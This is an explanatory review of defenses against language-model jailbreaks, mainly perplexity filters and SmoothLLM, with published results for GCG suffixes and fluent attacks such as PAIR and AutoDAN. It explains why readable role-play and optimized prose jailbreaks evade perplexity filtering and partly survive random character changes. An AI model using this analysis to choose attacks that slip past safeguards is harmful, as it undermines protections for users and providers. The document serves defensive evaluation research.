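# Perplexity filters and input-transformation defenses against fluent jailbreaks

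## Gibberish suffixes, fluent jailbreaks and how a defense is scored

Perplexity filters and input transformations are defenses against prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a language model, and both act before the model answers. A perplexity filter measures how unlikely a prompt's text is according to a language model, and blocks or flags the prompt if it is too unlikely. An input transformation changes the prompt, for example by altering random characters or rewording the whole, to try to break the attack while keeping the request. Researchers published the first of these defenses between August and October 2023. They appealed largely because they avoid the expense of retraining the model. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) objected that most older defenses require retraining, which is too expensive at this scale and impossible for outsiders if the model is closed.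 A filter or a transformation needs only the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine safety-trained models with input and output filters as increasingly studied and deployed, but adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "Studying" may be one token or two, "study" and "ing". The model learns to predict the next token by training on a vast amount of internet text, which includes malware and hate speech. Developers therefore train it further, on examples and on people's ratings of its answers, to decline harmful requests with a message such as "I'm sorry, but I can't do that". This stage is called safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

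Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for attacks and defenses, put this formally. Given a harmful goal G, the attacker looks for a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where LLM(P) is the model's answer and JUDGE decides whether that answer fulfils the goal. P may be any sequence of tokens, of any length. Nothing in the definition requires it to look odd, so a defense that relies on the look of P protects against only some of the prompts that satisfy the formula.

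### The two kinds of attack text

Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for adversarial suffixes, on 27 July 2023. An adversarial suffix is a string that the attacker appends to a harmful request to make the model comply. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of GCG with 20-token suffixes. The request stays in plain English, but the suffix is an unreadable mix of word fragments, stray brackets and scraps of code, because the search doesn't reward readability.

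Gibberish suffixes have high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them a low probability, and perplexity filters use this to detect them. They are also fragile. Robey and colleagues found that changing a small share of a suffix's characters usually stops it from working, so some defenses change characters at random. Suffixes were alarming because they could be generated automatically. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 attack prompts for their tests in 50 hours on one graphics processor, and Zou and colleagues had already shown that suffixes found on freely available models could also work on commercial ones such as ChatGPT.

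A fluent jailbreak is written in ordinary, readable language, and people wrote the first ones by hand. Many use role-play, casting the model as a character. The leaderboard that Chao and colleagues maintain lists the most popular prompt from the website Jailbreak Chat with a date of 1 March 2023, almost five months before GCG.

Automated versions followed in October 2023. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), one language model writes and revises jailbreaks against another, producing prose that a person could have typed. Two separate methods from the same month are both called AutoDAN. The one by Liu and colleagues uses a genetic search, which varies a pool of texts and keeps the most promising, to produce readable sentences and paragraphs. The one in Zhu and colleagues' *AutoDAN* (2023) builds a readable text token by token. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language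 Models*, a survey by Yi and colleagues (2024), describes both AutoDAN methods as able to get past perplexity filters.

Later papers make the same distinction in different terms. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes token-based attacks such as GCG from prompt-level attacks such as PAIR. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns instructions hidden in material such as emails, separates attack text that humans can interpret from text that they cannot. It predicts that a perplexity filter will work only on the text that humans cannot interpret.

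These labels conflate how a text was made with how it reads. In July 2023 this mattered little, since the best-known optimizer produced gibberish and people produced prose. But the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues uses gradients, as GCG does, and produces readable text. A filter has access only to the text, so readability is what matters for a defense. Some attacks fit neither label well, such as one in the JailbreakBench collection that joins a hand-written template to a machine-optimized string.

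### What the first tests could show

| Date of first version | Attack or defense | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | Role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | Fluent attack, written by a person |
| 27 July 2023 | GCG | Unreadable suffix |
| August 2023 | Perplexity detection | Defense |
| September 2023 | Perplexity filter, paraphrasing, retokenization | Defenses |
| 5 October 2023 | SmoothLLM | Defense |
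| 12 October 2023 | PAIR | Fluent attack, written by a language model |
| October 2023 | AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Fluent attack, from a genetic search |
| October 2023 | AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | Fluent attack, built token by token |

Some fluent jailbreaks had therefore been public for months when researchers tested the first defenses. Automated ones appeared during or just after those tests.

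In their introduction, Jain and colleagues limit their study to attacks "algorithmically crafted using optimizers", though they write that all deliberate attacks are adversarial in a sense. They chose these attacks because a program can discover them automatically and because they easily get past safeguards that rely on hand-written training data. Their background section cites several earlier attacks that people found by trial and error.

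A test on GCG suffixes can show how a defense fares against the optimizer that researchers had in the summer of 2023, but not how it fares against a role-play prompt or an optimizer that produces prose. Jain and colleagues left the question of prose-producing optimizers open, and named better text optimizers as the development most likely to change their conclusions. The two AutoDANs appeared the month after their paper.

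The other two early papers are harder to place because later revisions expanded both. Alon and Kamfonas revised theirs in November 2023, and that version includes a set of human-written jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues submitted *SmoothLLM* a week before PAIR appeared, but their June 2024 revision also reports tests against PAIR, which all four of them had helped create.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer. For n pairs of a harmful request G and a suffix S, Robey and colleagues define it as

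ASR = (1/n) × Σ JB(LLM([G; S])),

where [G; S] is the request with the suffix attached, and JB equals 1 if a judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 if not. To score a defense, one puts the defended model in place of LLM. An ASR of 0.05 then means that five attempts in a hundred worked.

That number means little without the ASR of the same attack when there is no defense and the rate at which the model answers the bare request when there is no attack. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the open chat model Vicuna-7B complied with 5% of plain harmful requests and Alpaca-7B with 95%, so a defense that only disables suffixes can do very little for Alpaca.

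The requests come mostly from two collections. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, is a list of harmful requests in plain English. JBB-Behaviors, which Chao and colleagues assembled for JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Eighteen come from AdvBench, 27 from other existing sets, and 55 are new. Both collections contain only the requests, and researchers add the attack text to each one. The choice of collection affects the score. GCG did slightly worse on JBB-Behaviors than in earlier reports, which Chao and colleagues attribute mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

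Judges can be people, simple rules or other language models, and the automatic ones vary widely in accuracy. To choose one, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 pairs of jailbreak prompts and responses, added 100 harmless examples, and compared six automatic judges with the resulting labels. A rule from the GCG paper that looks for set phrases agreed with the labels in 56.0% of cases and marked 64.2% of the harmless answers as harmful. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B each agreed in a little over 90%. Llama Guard, a classifier built for this task, marked only 9.0% of the harmless answers as harmful but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones.

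Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what such errors do to an ASR. Let α be the true success rate. If a judge recognizes a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly marks a share FPR of the harmless ones, then on average

reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose a defense lowers the true attack success rate to 5%. Based on error rates from those 300 examples, the formula gives a reported rate of about 16% for the Llama-3-70B judge and about 66% for the phrase-matching rule. These figures are probably too high, since a flat refusal is easier to judge than many of the answers in that set. But when few attacks succeed, harmless answers misjudged as harmful can make up most of the reported successes.

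Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that unreadable suffixes may be more likely than fluent jailbreaks to produce confused answers that judges mistake for compliance. If so, GCG's scores against undefended models are somewhat too high, and some of the attacks that a defense appears to stop by disabling the suffix had never succeeded.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and GCG 0.31 on the same model. The GCG score was based on one answer per request, while the other was based on the best of 392. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the output very random. They found at least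 one apparent success for 83% of the requests, though by their own account many requests in that set are not really harmful, which raises the figure. Retries matter for a randomized defense such as SmoothLLM because an attacker can send the same prompt again and face a new set of random changes.

### Counting false alarms

A defense that blocks every prompt has an ASR of zero. For this reason, Robey and colleagues require a defense to avoid needless conservatism, and papers also report false positives, which are harmless prompts that the defense blocks or flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that are blocked or flagged. Plenty of harmless text has high perplexity, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives code, web addresses and mathematics as examples.

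Even a low false positive rate can be a serious problem, because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks in ordinary use. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that catches every attack but has a 1% false positive rate still stops about ten harmless prompts for each attack.

An input transformation may worsen answers to ordinary questions even if it blocks nothing, because it alters those prompts too. Researchers look for this effect with general tests of answer quality. JBB-Behaviors offers a quicker check, a set of 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Chao and colleagues use it to spot defenses that refuse too much, but they warn that it does not replace the general tests.

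### What the attacker knows

In a white-box test, the attacker knows every part of the model and the defense, including their parameters. In a gray-box test, some key part stays secret, such as the detector or the model's parameters. Jain and colleagues treat white-box robustness as an aspiration and gray-box robustness as the sensible target, because companies keep the parameters of models like ChatGPT secret, and anyone who has a model's parameters can train the refusals away and doesn't need a jailbreak. Jain and colleagues would also limit how much computation the attacker can use, arguing that a defense is valuable if it makes attacks require much more computation, even if it can be broken in principle.

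A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks made before, and without regard to, the defense under test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against that particular defense. Attackers can adapt without full access to the system. Even in a gray-box setting, knowing that a system has a perplexity filter is reason enough to prefer readable text.

Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and most published comparisons between defenses rely on them. They also tend to favor the defense. Chao and colleagues note that their own evaluation, which replays prompts that attacks had found against undefended models, gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. An attacker who knows about the defense can use every prompt in the static set and try others too. A high ASR on a static set is therefore good evidence against a defense, but a low one doesn't show how well the defense would work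 once attackers adapt to it.

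## The perplexity filter and its authors' tests

For each position in a text, a language model computes how probable every possible next token is, given the tokens before it. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into a single score. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, Yi and colleagues give the standard formula:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token, given the ones before it. Its negative logarithm is close to zero for an almost certain token and grows as the token becomes less likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so perplexity is the exponential of the average number of nats per token. A perplexity of 33 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as random picks from 33 equally likely tokens. Because the formula takes an average, a text doesn't score higher just for being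 long.

A prompt's perplexity depends on the model that computes it as well as on the text. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, while Jain and colleagues had each chat model score the prompts meant for it. Models with different training text and different sets of tokens give the same prompt different perplexities, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. The protected model already computes the probabilities needed for the score, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out, so a well-built filter that uses this model may need no extra computation.

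The plain filter blocks a prompt if the perplexity of the whole prompt exceeds a threshold. The windowed filter computes perplexity separately for each short stretch of the prompt and blocks the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. Windows help because a short burst of gibberish may barely raise the average across a long prompt.

### A worked example

This table uses invented prompts and numbers. It assumes that the windows are 10 tokens long and that every token in a given kind of text is equally surprising, which is never true of real text.

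| Invented prompt | Tokens | Average nats per token | Perplexity of the whole | Highest window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain English | 30 | 3.5 | 33 | 33 |
| The same request with a gibberish suffix | 50 | 5.7 | 299 | 8,100 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 300 | 3.2 | 25 | 25 |
| Long passage of prose with the same suffix | 500 | 3.4 | 31 | 8,100 |

The suffix has 20 tokens at 9 nats each. The request and suffix together average (30 × 3.5 + 20 × 9) / 50 = 5.7 nats per token, which is a perplexity of e^5.7, or about 299. A window entirely inside the suffix has a perplexity of e^9, or about 8,100.

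A plain filter with a threshold of 200 would block the request with the suffix but pass the long passage, even though it ends in the same gibberish. A windowed filter with a threshold of 1,000 would block both. The size of the local jump in perplexity depends on the scoring model. *LatentBreak* (2025), which tests a jailbreak method against several such detectors, notes that some models register these jumps less well than others.

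Neither filter would block the role-play jailbreak, because perplexity measures a text's fluency rather than its intent. Lowering the threshold doesn't help. The role-play prompt has a lower perplexity than the bare request, and any threshold low enough to catch it would also block much ordinary writing.

A typo can also raise a harmless sentence's perplexity more than reversing its meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 136.60 for "This film is good" and 237.38 for "This film is bad", which is less than double. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the perplexity to 1,044.97, more than seven times the original, without changing the meaning.

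### Detecting GCG suffixes

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters each. They set the plain filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench. For the windowed filter, they used 10-token windows and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench. An AdvBench request without an adversarial suffix therefore always passes. This is deliberate, since the model's safety training is supposed to handle such requests and the filter only has to detect the suffix.

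They measured how many GCG prompts and how many ordinary instructions got past each filter. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a collection researchers use to compare the quality of chat models' answers.

| Model | GCG success rate without a filter | GCG prompts passing plain filter | GCG prompts passing windowed filter | Harmless prompts passing plain filter | Harmless prompts passing windowed filter |
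|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% | 0% | 88.94% | 85.22% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 0% | 0% | 97.27% | 96.15% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% | 0% | 94.29% | 83.85% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% | 0% | 95.65% | 97.52% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 0% | 0% | 92.42% | 92.92% |
| Average | | | | 93.71% | 91.13% |

The filter detects GCG almost perfectly. It missed prompts only on ChatGLM, where it missed 1%. Few of those are likely to have done harm, since GCG succeeded against ChatGLM only 4% of the time even without the filter. Jain and colleagues also tried suffixes optimized for low perplexity, which were harder to catch.

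Alon and Kamfonas got much the same result with a different scoring model. Nearly 90% of their 1,407 GCG prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. When they plotted perplexity against length, the prompts fell into two separate groups, and the low-perplexity group consisted of the search's starting prompts, which did not succeed as jailbreaks in their tests. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would have let these prompts through, but the model would have refused them.

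### The cost in false alarms

The filters also stopped harmless instructions, as the last two columns of the table show. On average, the plain filter stopped 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rates varied widely between models. The windowed filter stopped about 16% of harmless prompts on Guanaco but only 2.5% on ChatGLM, although Jain and colleagues chose every threshold by the same rule. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the windowed filter would on average stop almost 90 harmless prompts for each attack.

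Jain and colleagues call the filter "heavy-handed" when used alone and say that dropping one harmless query in ten would be untenable. They see more promise in using it for triage, where a provider could send high-perplexity prompts to another defense, such as paraphrasing, instead of rejecting them. A harmless prompt that the filter flagged would still get an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one. The provider could also use the flags as one of several signals to find malicious users.

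Many of the false positives probably come from where they set the threshold, which is the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request. Those requests are short sentences in plain English, so even the highest score among them is low for the variety of things people type into a chatbot. GCG suffixes tend to score far above it, so the threshold could be higher. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that adds safety checks to language models, describes a filter whose threshold is based on attacks instead. The filter uses a larger version of GPT-2 to score the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words. Its default threshold, 1,845.65, is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts that NVIDIA generated with GCG. NVIDIA reports that this catches 49 of the 50 and flags only 0.04% of harmless prompts.

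The first of those figures doesn't show how well the filter detects new attacks, because NVIDIA set the threshold using the same 50 prompts, and that choice guarantees a result of about 49. The low false-alarm rate is more informative, but several differences besides the threshold could help explain it. The check skips short prompts, a common source of false alarms, and the harmless examples came from a different mix of datasets. Another option is to fix the false-alarm rate first and accept the resulting detection rate, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) does with a filter based on counts of adjacent tokens.

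### Which harmless prompts score high

Raising the threshold still leaves some false alarms, because some harmless text is as hard to predict as gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas examined the harmless prompts that scored high and found short phrases, non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings and unusual symbols. They drew the harmless prompts from several large collections, including questions about passages of text, logic problems, instructions for writing Python and the human side of 3,000 conversations with GPT-4.

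Short phrases score high because the average covers few tokens. In a four-word sentence, one surprising token makes up a quarter of the score or more, and the model has few earlier words from which to predict it. "This film is goodd" would therefore fail the threshold of 1,000, while the same typo in a full page of text would hardly matter. One-token messages such as "Yes", "Continue" and "thanks" had no valid perplexity in the data of Alon and Kamfonas, because there was no earlier token from which to predict the only one. Such replies make sense in a conversation, so a filter ought to score them together with the messages that came before.

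Code, web addresses and mathematics have a different problem, which is that much of their content is arbitrary. You can't predict the article number in the second half of a web address from the first half, and a programmer can give a variable almost any name. A better scoring model would predict a programming language's grammar more accurately, but it still couldn't predict the numbers or names. A windowed filter is especially prone to false positives on such material, because a single line of it in a long, otherwise ordinary prompt is enough to trigger the filter.

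A fluent sentence in a less common language can get a high perplexity, mostly because the scoring model had little text in that language to learn from. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which presents a method for recognizing machine-written text, offers some indirect evidence. The method normally computes perplexity with GPT-Neo, and when GPT-2 was used instead, accuracy fell most on multilingual text. The paper attributes this to GPT-2's heavy bias toward English, which makes its probability estimates for other languages weaker and less stable. That experiment concerned a different task, so it supports the explanation but doesn't measure how many harmless prompts in, for instance, Swahili a jailbreak filter would block.

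NVIDIA warns of "significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code" and says its checks are intended only for English, but gives no rates by language. The 8.9% average from the AlpacaEval test is therefore a poor guide to how often the filter would flag any particular group of users. A programmer who pastes in error messages could trip it much more often than someone asking for a recipe.

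### Adding length to the score

Alon and Kamfonas tried to reduce the false alarms by also considering the prompt's length in tokens. They gave perplexity and length to LightGBM, a program that learns a large set of small decision trees from labeled examples. Unlike a single perplexity threshold, a tree could, for instance, classify a perplexity of 2,000 as harmless in a prompt of three tokens and as an attack in a prompt of fifty.

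To compare the two methods they used the F2 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, with recall R, the share of attacks that the method flags:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives recall more weight than precision, on the view that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm. The plain threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2% and the classifier 94.2%.

This is an improvement on the data Alon and Kamfonas had, but two things limit how far it carries over. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so the same classifier would get a different F2 score in a service where attacks are rarer than in the test data. The classifier also learned to recognize the output of only one attack program, GCG. GCG normally produces suffixes of a fixed number of tokens, and Alon and Kamfonas attached them to short requests, so length was unusually informative. An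 attacker who put the same suffix at the end of a long document would change both the perplexity and the length.

### Jailbreaks written by people

Alon and Kamfonas also tested their classifier on handwritten jailbreaks from a public collection of 79 prompts whose writers claimed to have broken GPT-4's safeguards. The test set included 23 of these prompts, and the classifier caught none. Because the sample is so small, the true detection rate could be as high as about 12%, but even that would be too low for a useful defense.

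The main weakness of perplexity filtering was visible almost from the start. The test appears in the November 2023 revision of the paper, about ten weeks after the first version. Alon and Kamfonas limited their claim to adversarial suffixes, recommending perplexity in their abstract for detecting "this type of exploit". Jain and colleagues were similarly careful in September 2023, writing that attack strings have high perplexity because they are gibberish, and that this holds only when they are gibberish.

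A much later test supports the same conclusion, although it is weaker evidence than its headline number suggests. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and ran them against six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They applied a perplexity detector at five thresholds, producing 3,000 records, and report that it flagged none of them. The jailbreak had succeeded in 346 of the records.

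Those 3,000 records come from only 100 different prompts. The detector was a variant of the one Alon and Kamfonas built, with a window of 10 tokens and thresholds between 2 and 10 on what the paper calls a token ratio. Pratap and colleagues reported no test of this detector on GCG suffixes, which would have shown whether it can detect any attack. They also don't explain why the success rate on one model, Phi-4, was 24% with no defense and 11% with a filter that supposedly never flagged a prompt. Still, the theory predicts that the filter won't flag prompts of this kind, and Google saw a similar divide between readable and unreadable attacks when it tested a perplexity filter on Gemini.

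NVIDIA offers a second check that flags long, fluent prompts instead of those with high perplexity. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is high. Many handwritten jailbreaks are long and fluent because they take several paragraphs to set up a character and a scene. The result averaged 89.79 on a mixed set of jailbreaks and 27.11 on other prompts. NVIDIA uses 89.79 as the default threshold, which catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.44% of the other prompts.

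Some of those apparent mistakes were errors in the dataset's labels. Many others resembled system prompts, the instructions developers write to tell a model how to behave in their product, which are also fluent and several paragraphs long. The highest result in the dataset, 3,418.62, came from a prompt that NVIDIA had classed as harmless.

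## SmoothLLM and its authors' tests

SmoothLLM relies on the fragility of GCG suffixes instead of their high perplexity. Robey and colleagues ran GCG on the requests in AdvBench against two open chat models, Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 7B Chat. The resulting suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. They then changed random characters in each suffix, left the request alone, and tried again. The success rate fell by at least half at nearly every level tested, from 5% to 20% of the suffix's characters. With 10% changed, or about ten characters in an average suffix, it fell below 1% for some kinds of change, though the paper's text and chart caption differ on which kinds.

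The way GCG finds suffixes probably explains this. The search keeps the strings that work best exactly as written, without favoring those that would still work if altered. GCG also chooses whole tokens, and changing one character can split a token into several others, giving the model a noticeably different sequence.

### Copies, random changes and a vote

A single round of random changes might miss the characters that matter, so SmoothLLM makes several altered copies of the prompt. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, a technique in image recognition that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common label. For a prompt P, SmoothLLM works like this:

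1. Make N copies of P.
2. Alter q% of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Send every copy to the model and collect the N answers.
4. Judge each answer, giving it a 1 if it looks like a successful jailbreak and a 0 if not.
5. Take a vote V, which is 1 if more than half of the answers scored 1, and 0 otherwise.
6. Return one of the answers that agrees with V, picked at random.

SmoothLLM can alter a copy in three ways. An insertion adds a random character after each chosen position. A swap replaces each chosen character with a random one. A patch overwrites one continuous block with random characters. The random characters come from a set of 100 that includes letters, digits, punctuation and spaces.

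SmoothLLM alters characters throughout the prompt because it cannot detect where a suffix begins or whether there is one. Attacks on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. With q at 10%, a swap changes 16 characters in a prompt of that length, on average about nine in the suffix and seven in the request.

SmoothLLM never blocks a prompt. In its last step, if most of the answers look like jailbreaks, it returns one of them. This makes sense given how Robey and colleagues judged answers in their GCG tests. They used the phrase-matching rule from the GCG paper, which counts any answer without a stock refusal as a jailbreak, even a good answer to a question about bread. The vote therefore shows whether the model refuses most of the copies. The model seldom refuses a harmless question, so a user who asks one gets an answer.

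Voting strengthens whichever result is more common. Suppose that altered copies of a GCG prompt succeed 20% of the time. The chance that six or more of ten copies succeed is then only 0.6%. But if altered copies of another attack succeed 80% of the time, that chance is 97%, so the vote protects the model less well than a single altered copy would. More copies help only against attacks that the random changes usually break. The SmoothLLM paper also derives a formula for the chance that the defense stops a suffix, which depends on how many changed characters it takes to disable that suffix.

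### Results against GCG

When SmoothLLM swapped characters in more than six copies of the prompt, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Much of that drop came from going from one query to two. With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, the rate was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The voting rule counts a tie as safe, so an attack on two copies has to succeed on both.

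Running GCG for longer didn't help the attacker much against SmoothLLM. The team saved suffixes at ten points during the search and tested each one. Later suffixes did better against the undefended model, but with enough copies and enough altered characters, SmoothLLM still brought their success rate close to zero.

The phrase-matching judge errs mostly by counting too many successes, which makes success rates below 1% more convincing. With four copies or fewer, altering 20% of the characters sometimes produced a higher success rate than altering fewer, because the prompts became so garbled that the model replied that they made no sense. That reply contains no stock refusal, so the judge counted it as a jailbreak. The attack had failed in those cases, but the model would not have understood a harmless question garbled that badly either. Robey and colleagues therefore advise keeping q small.

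They also point out that AdvBench is repetitive. Of its 520 requests, 24 ask for almost the same bomb-making instructions, so a success rate over the full set is based on fewer than 520 distinct cases.

SmoothLLM needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers, so the team could also test it on commercial models. In a single trial, they sent five of these models suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna. Without a defense, the suffixes succeeded 28.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, 24.9% on Google's PaLM 2, 5.6% on GPT-4, 1.6% on Claude 2 and 1.3% on Claude 1. With SmoothLLM, every rate was below 1%. The results for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are some evidence that the defense works, but the rates for the two Claude models were already too low to improve much.

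Those commercial results come from a chart that shows each model's best outcome among 30 settings (five values of q combined with six of N). Picking the best setting after seeing the results overstates how well the defense works, because a provider has to choose one before the attacks arrive. The choice probably matters little for GCG, which many settings stop, but it matters more for fluent attacks. A similar chart in the June 2024 version shows PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 falling by a factor of 29, while the same paper's test at one fixed setting shows a drop from 76% to 12%, a factor of about six.

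### PAIR and the perplexity filter

That fixed-setting test is the most informative one in the paper, because it sets SmoothLLM beside a perplexity filter on both kinds of attack. Robey and colleagues used the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors, with attack prompts that GCG and PAIR had already produced for JailbreakBench, so this is a static attack set. SmoothLLM made ten copies and altered 5% of the characters. The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain request in the set, the same rule that Jain and colleagues used. These are the success rates on Vicuna:

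| Defense | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 82% |
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 81% |
| SmoothLLM | 1% | 47% |

The filter and SmoothLLM worked about equally well against GCG. Across 100 requests each to Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GCG succeeded twice with the filter (0.5%) and three times with SmoothLLM (0.75%). Even deleting every word that isn't in a dictionary brought the average success rate down to 3.75%. A provider worried only about gibberish suffixes would do as well with the filter, which doesn't need ten answers to every prompt as SmoothLLM does.

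On Vicuna, the perplexity filter stopped almost none of PAIR's prompts, as expected from how perplexity works, while SmoothLLM stopped many. The filter's result also serves as a control. The filter passes prompts to the model unchanged, and 81 of the 82 successful attacks still worked, so simply resending PAIR's prompts doesn't make them fail. The drop to a 47% success rate under SmoothLLM must therefore come from the random changes and the vote. Still, more than half of the attacks that worked on the undefended model also worked against SmoothLLM.

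SmoothLLM's effect on the other models varied:

| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Llama 2 resisted both attacks without the defense, so its results add little evidence. For PAIR, the drop is by far the largest on GPT-3.5, but that result needs some caution. OpenAI can change a model after someone finds an attack and before someone replays it, and an attack that fails for that reason looks like a success for the defense. In an earlier experiment, Robey and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched GPT-4, because GCG suffixes from Vicuna worked on it only 5.6% of the time, compared with 34.5% in the original GCG paper about two months before.

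Small differences in these tables mean very little, because SmoothLLM alters characters at random and its results vary slightly from run to run. A second table in the same paper gives GCG's success rate against SmoothLLM on GPT-4 as 3% instead of 0%, at the same values of N and q.

### Why prose survives typos

A swap at q = 5% changes three of the 68 characters in the invented, harmless role-play prompt "You are a retired sea captain telling your grandson about the storm." One possible result is "You are a reQired sea captain tellinV your grandson abouk the storm." This is still easy to read for people and for a language model trained on a lot of badly typed internet text.

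Prose is redundant enough that a reader can usually recover a misspelled word from its other letters and the surrounding words. A role-play jailbreak works through its scene and characters, which the prompt may establish over several paragraphs, and no single letter is essential to them. Changing 5% of the characters in English text damages roughly one word in four. A GCG suffix lacks this redundancy, since the neighboring tokens give no clue to what a damaged token was.

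SmoothLLM relies on the fact that an adversarial suffix stops working after far fewer character changes than it takes to make the request unreadable. A fluent jailbreak is made of the same kind of text as the request, so both fail at about the same point. Raising q, the percentage of characters changed, would eventually make the jailbreak unreadable, but it would do the same to every other prompt.

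SmoothLLM stopped some of PAIR's prompts, plausibly because PAIR needs only a prompt that works, not one that works by a wide margin. Some of its prompts may only just overcome the model's training, and a few typos could be enough to make the model refuse. The vote would then stop those prompts and let the more robust ones through. If that is right, adding copies won't reduce the remaining 47% much, because the model complies with most altered versions of those prompts. Changing the wording would more directly disrupt an attack that depends on meaning, and all four SmoothLLM authors later worked on such a defense in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*.

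### The cost in queries

SmoothLLM generates N answers for every prompt, harmless or not. A service that uses ten copies generates ten answers, discards nine, and pays for the extra computation. The user may not notice much delay, since a graphics processor can work on several copies at once. On Vicuna with swaps, going from two copies to ten raised the average time per prompt from 3.66 to 4.21 seconds.

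Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM takes far less computation than the attack it defends against. GCG in its default form makes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, which takes 90 minutes to two hours on the hardware they used. That is 25,600 times as many queries as SmoothLLM makes with ten copies of a prompt, and 128,000 times as many as it makes with two. The defender's advantage is therefore four to five orders of magnitude, which is still large but smaller than the five to six they report.

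A larger problem is that an attacker can compute a suffix once and reuse it, while the provider has to run the defense on every prompt from every user. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a service that uses ten copies of each prompt generates 9,000 extra answers for each attack.

The comparison also depends on the attack being GCG. Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reports that PAIR takes 34 seconds and costs about three cents per successful jailbreak, on average. Generating ten answers to every prompt no longer seems cheap compared with that attack.

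### The cost in accuracy

Typos also make ordinary answers worse. The team measured this by running SmoothLLM on three standard question sets. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense with two possible answers per question, OpenBookQA tests elementary science with four, and ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognize toxic statements. The table gives the percentage of questions Llama 2 answered correctly, and its last row gives the score from guessing.

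| Setting | PIQA | OpenBookQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.7 | 33.8 | 51.6 |
| q = 2%, N = 10, swaps | 66.5 | 31.4 | 49.8 |
| q = 5%, N = 10, swaps | 62.1 | 23.2 | 46.0 |
| q = 5%, N = 10, patches | 67.0 | 26.8 | 50.4 |
| q = 5%, N = 20, swaps | 64.3 | 24.8 | 46.5 |
| q = 5%, N = 20, patches | 70.3 | 25.6 | 49.3 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 |

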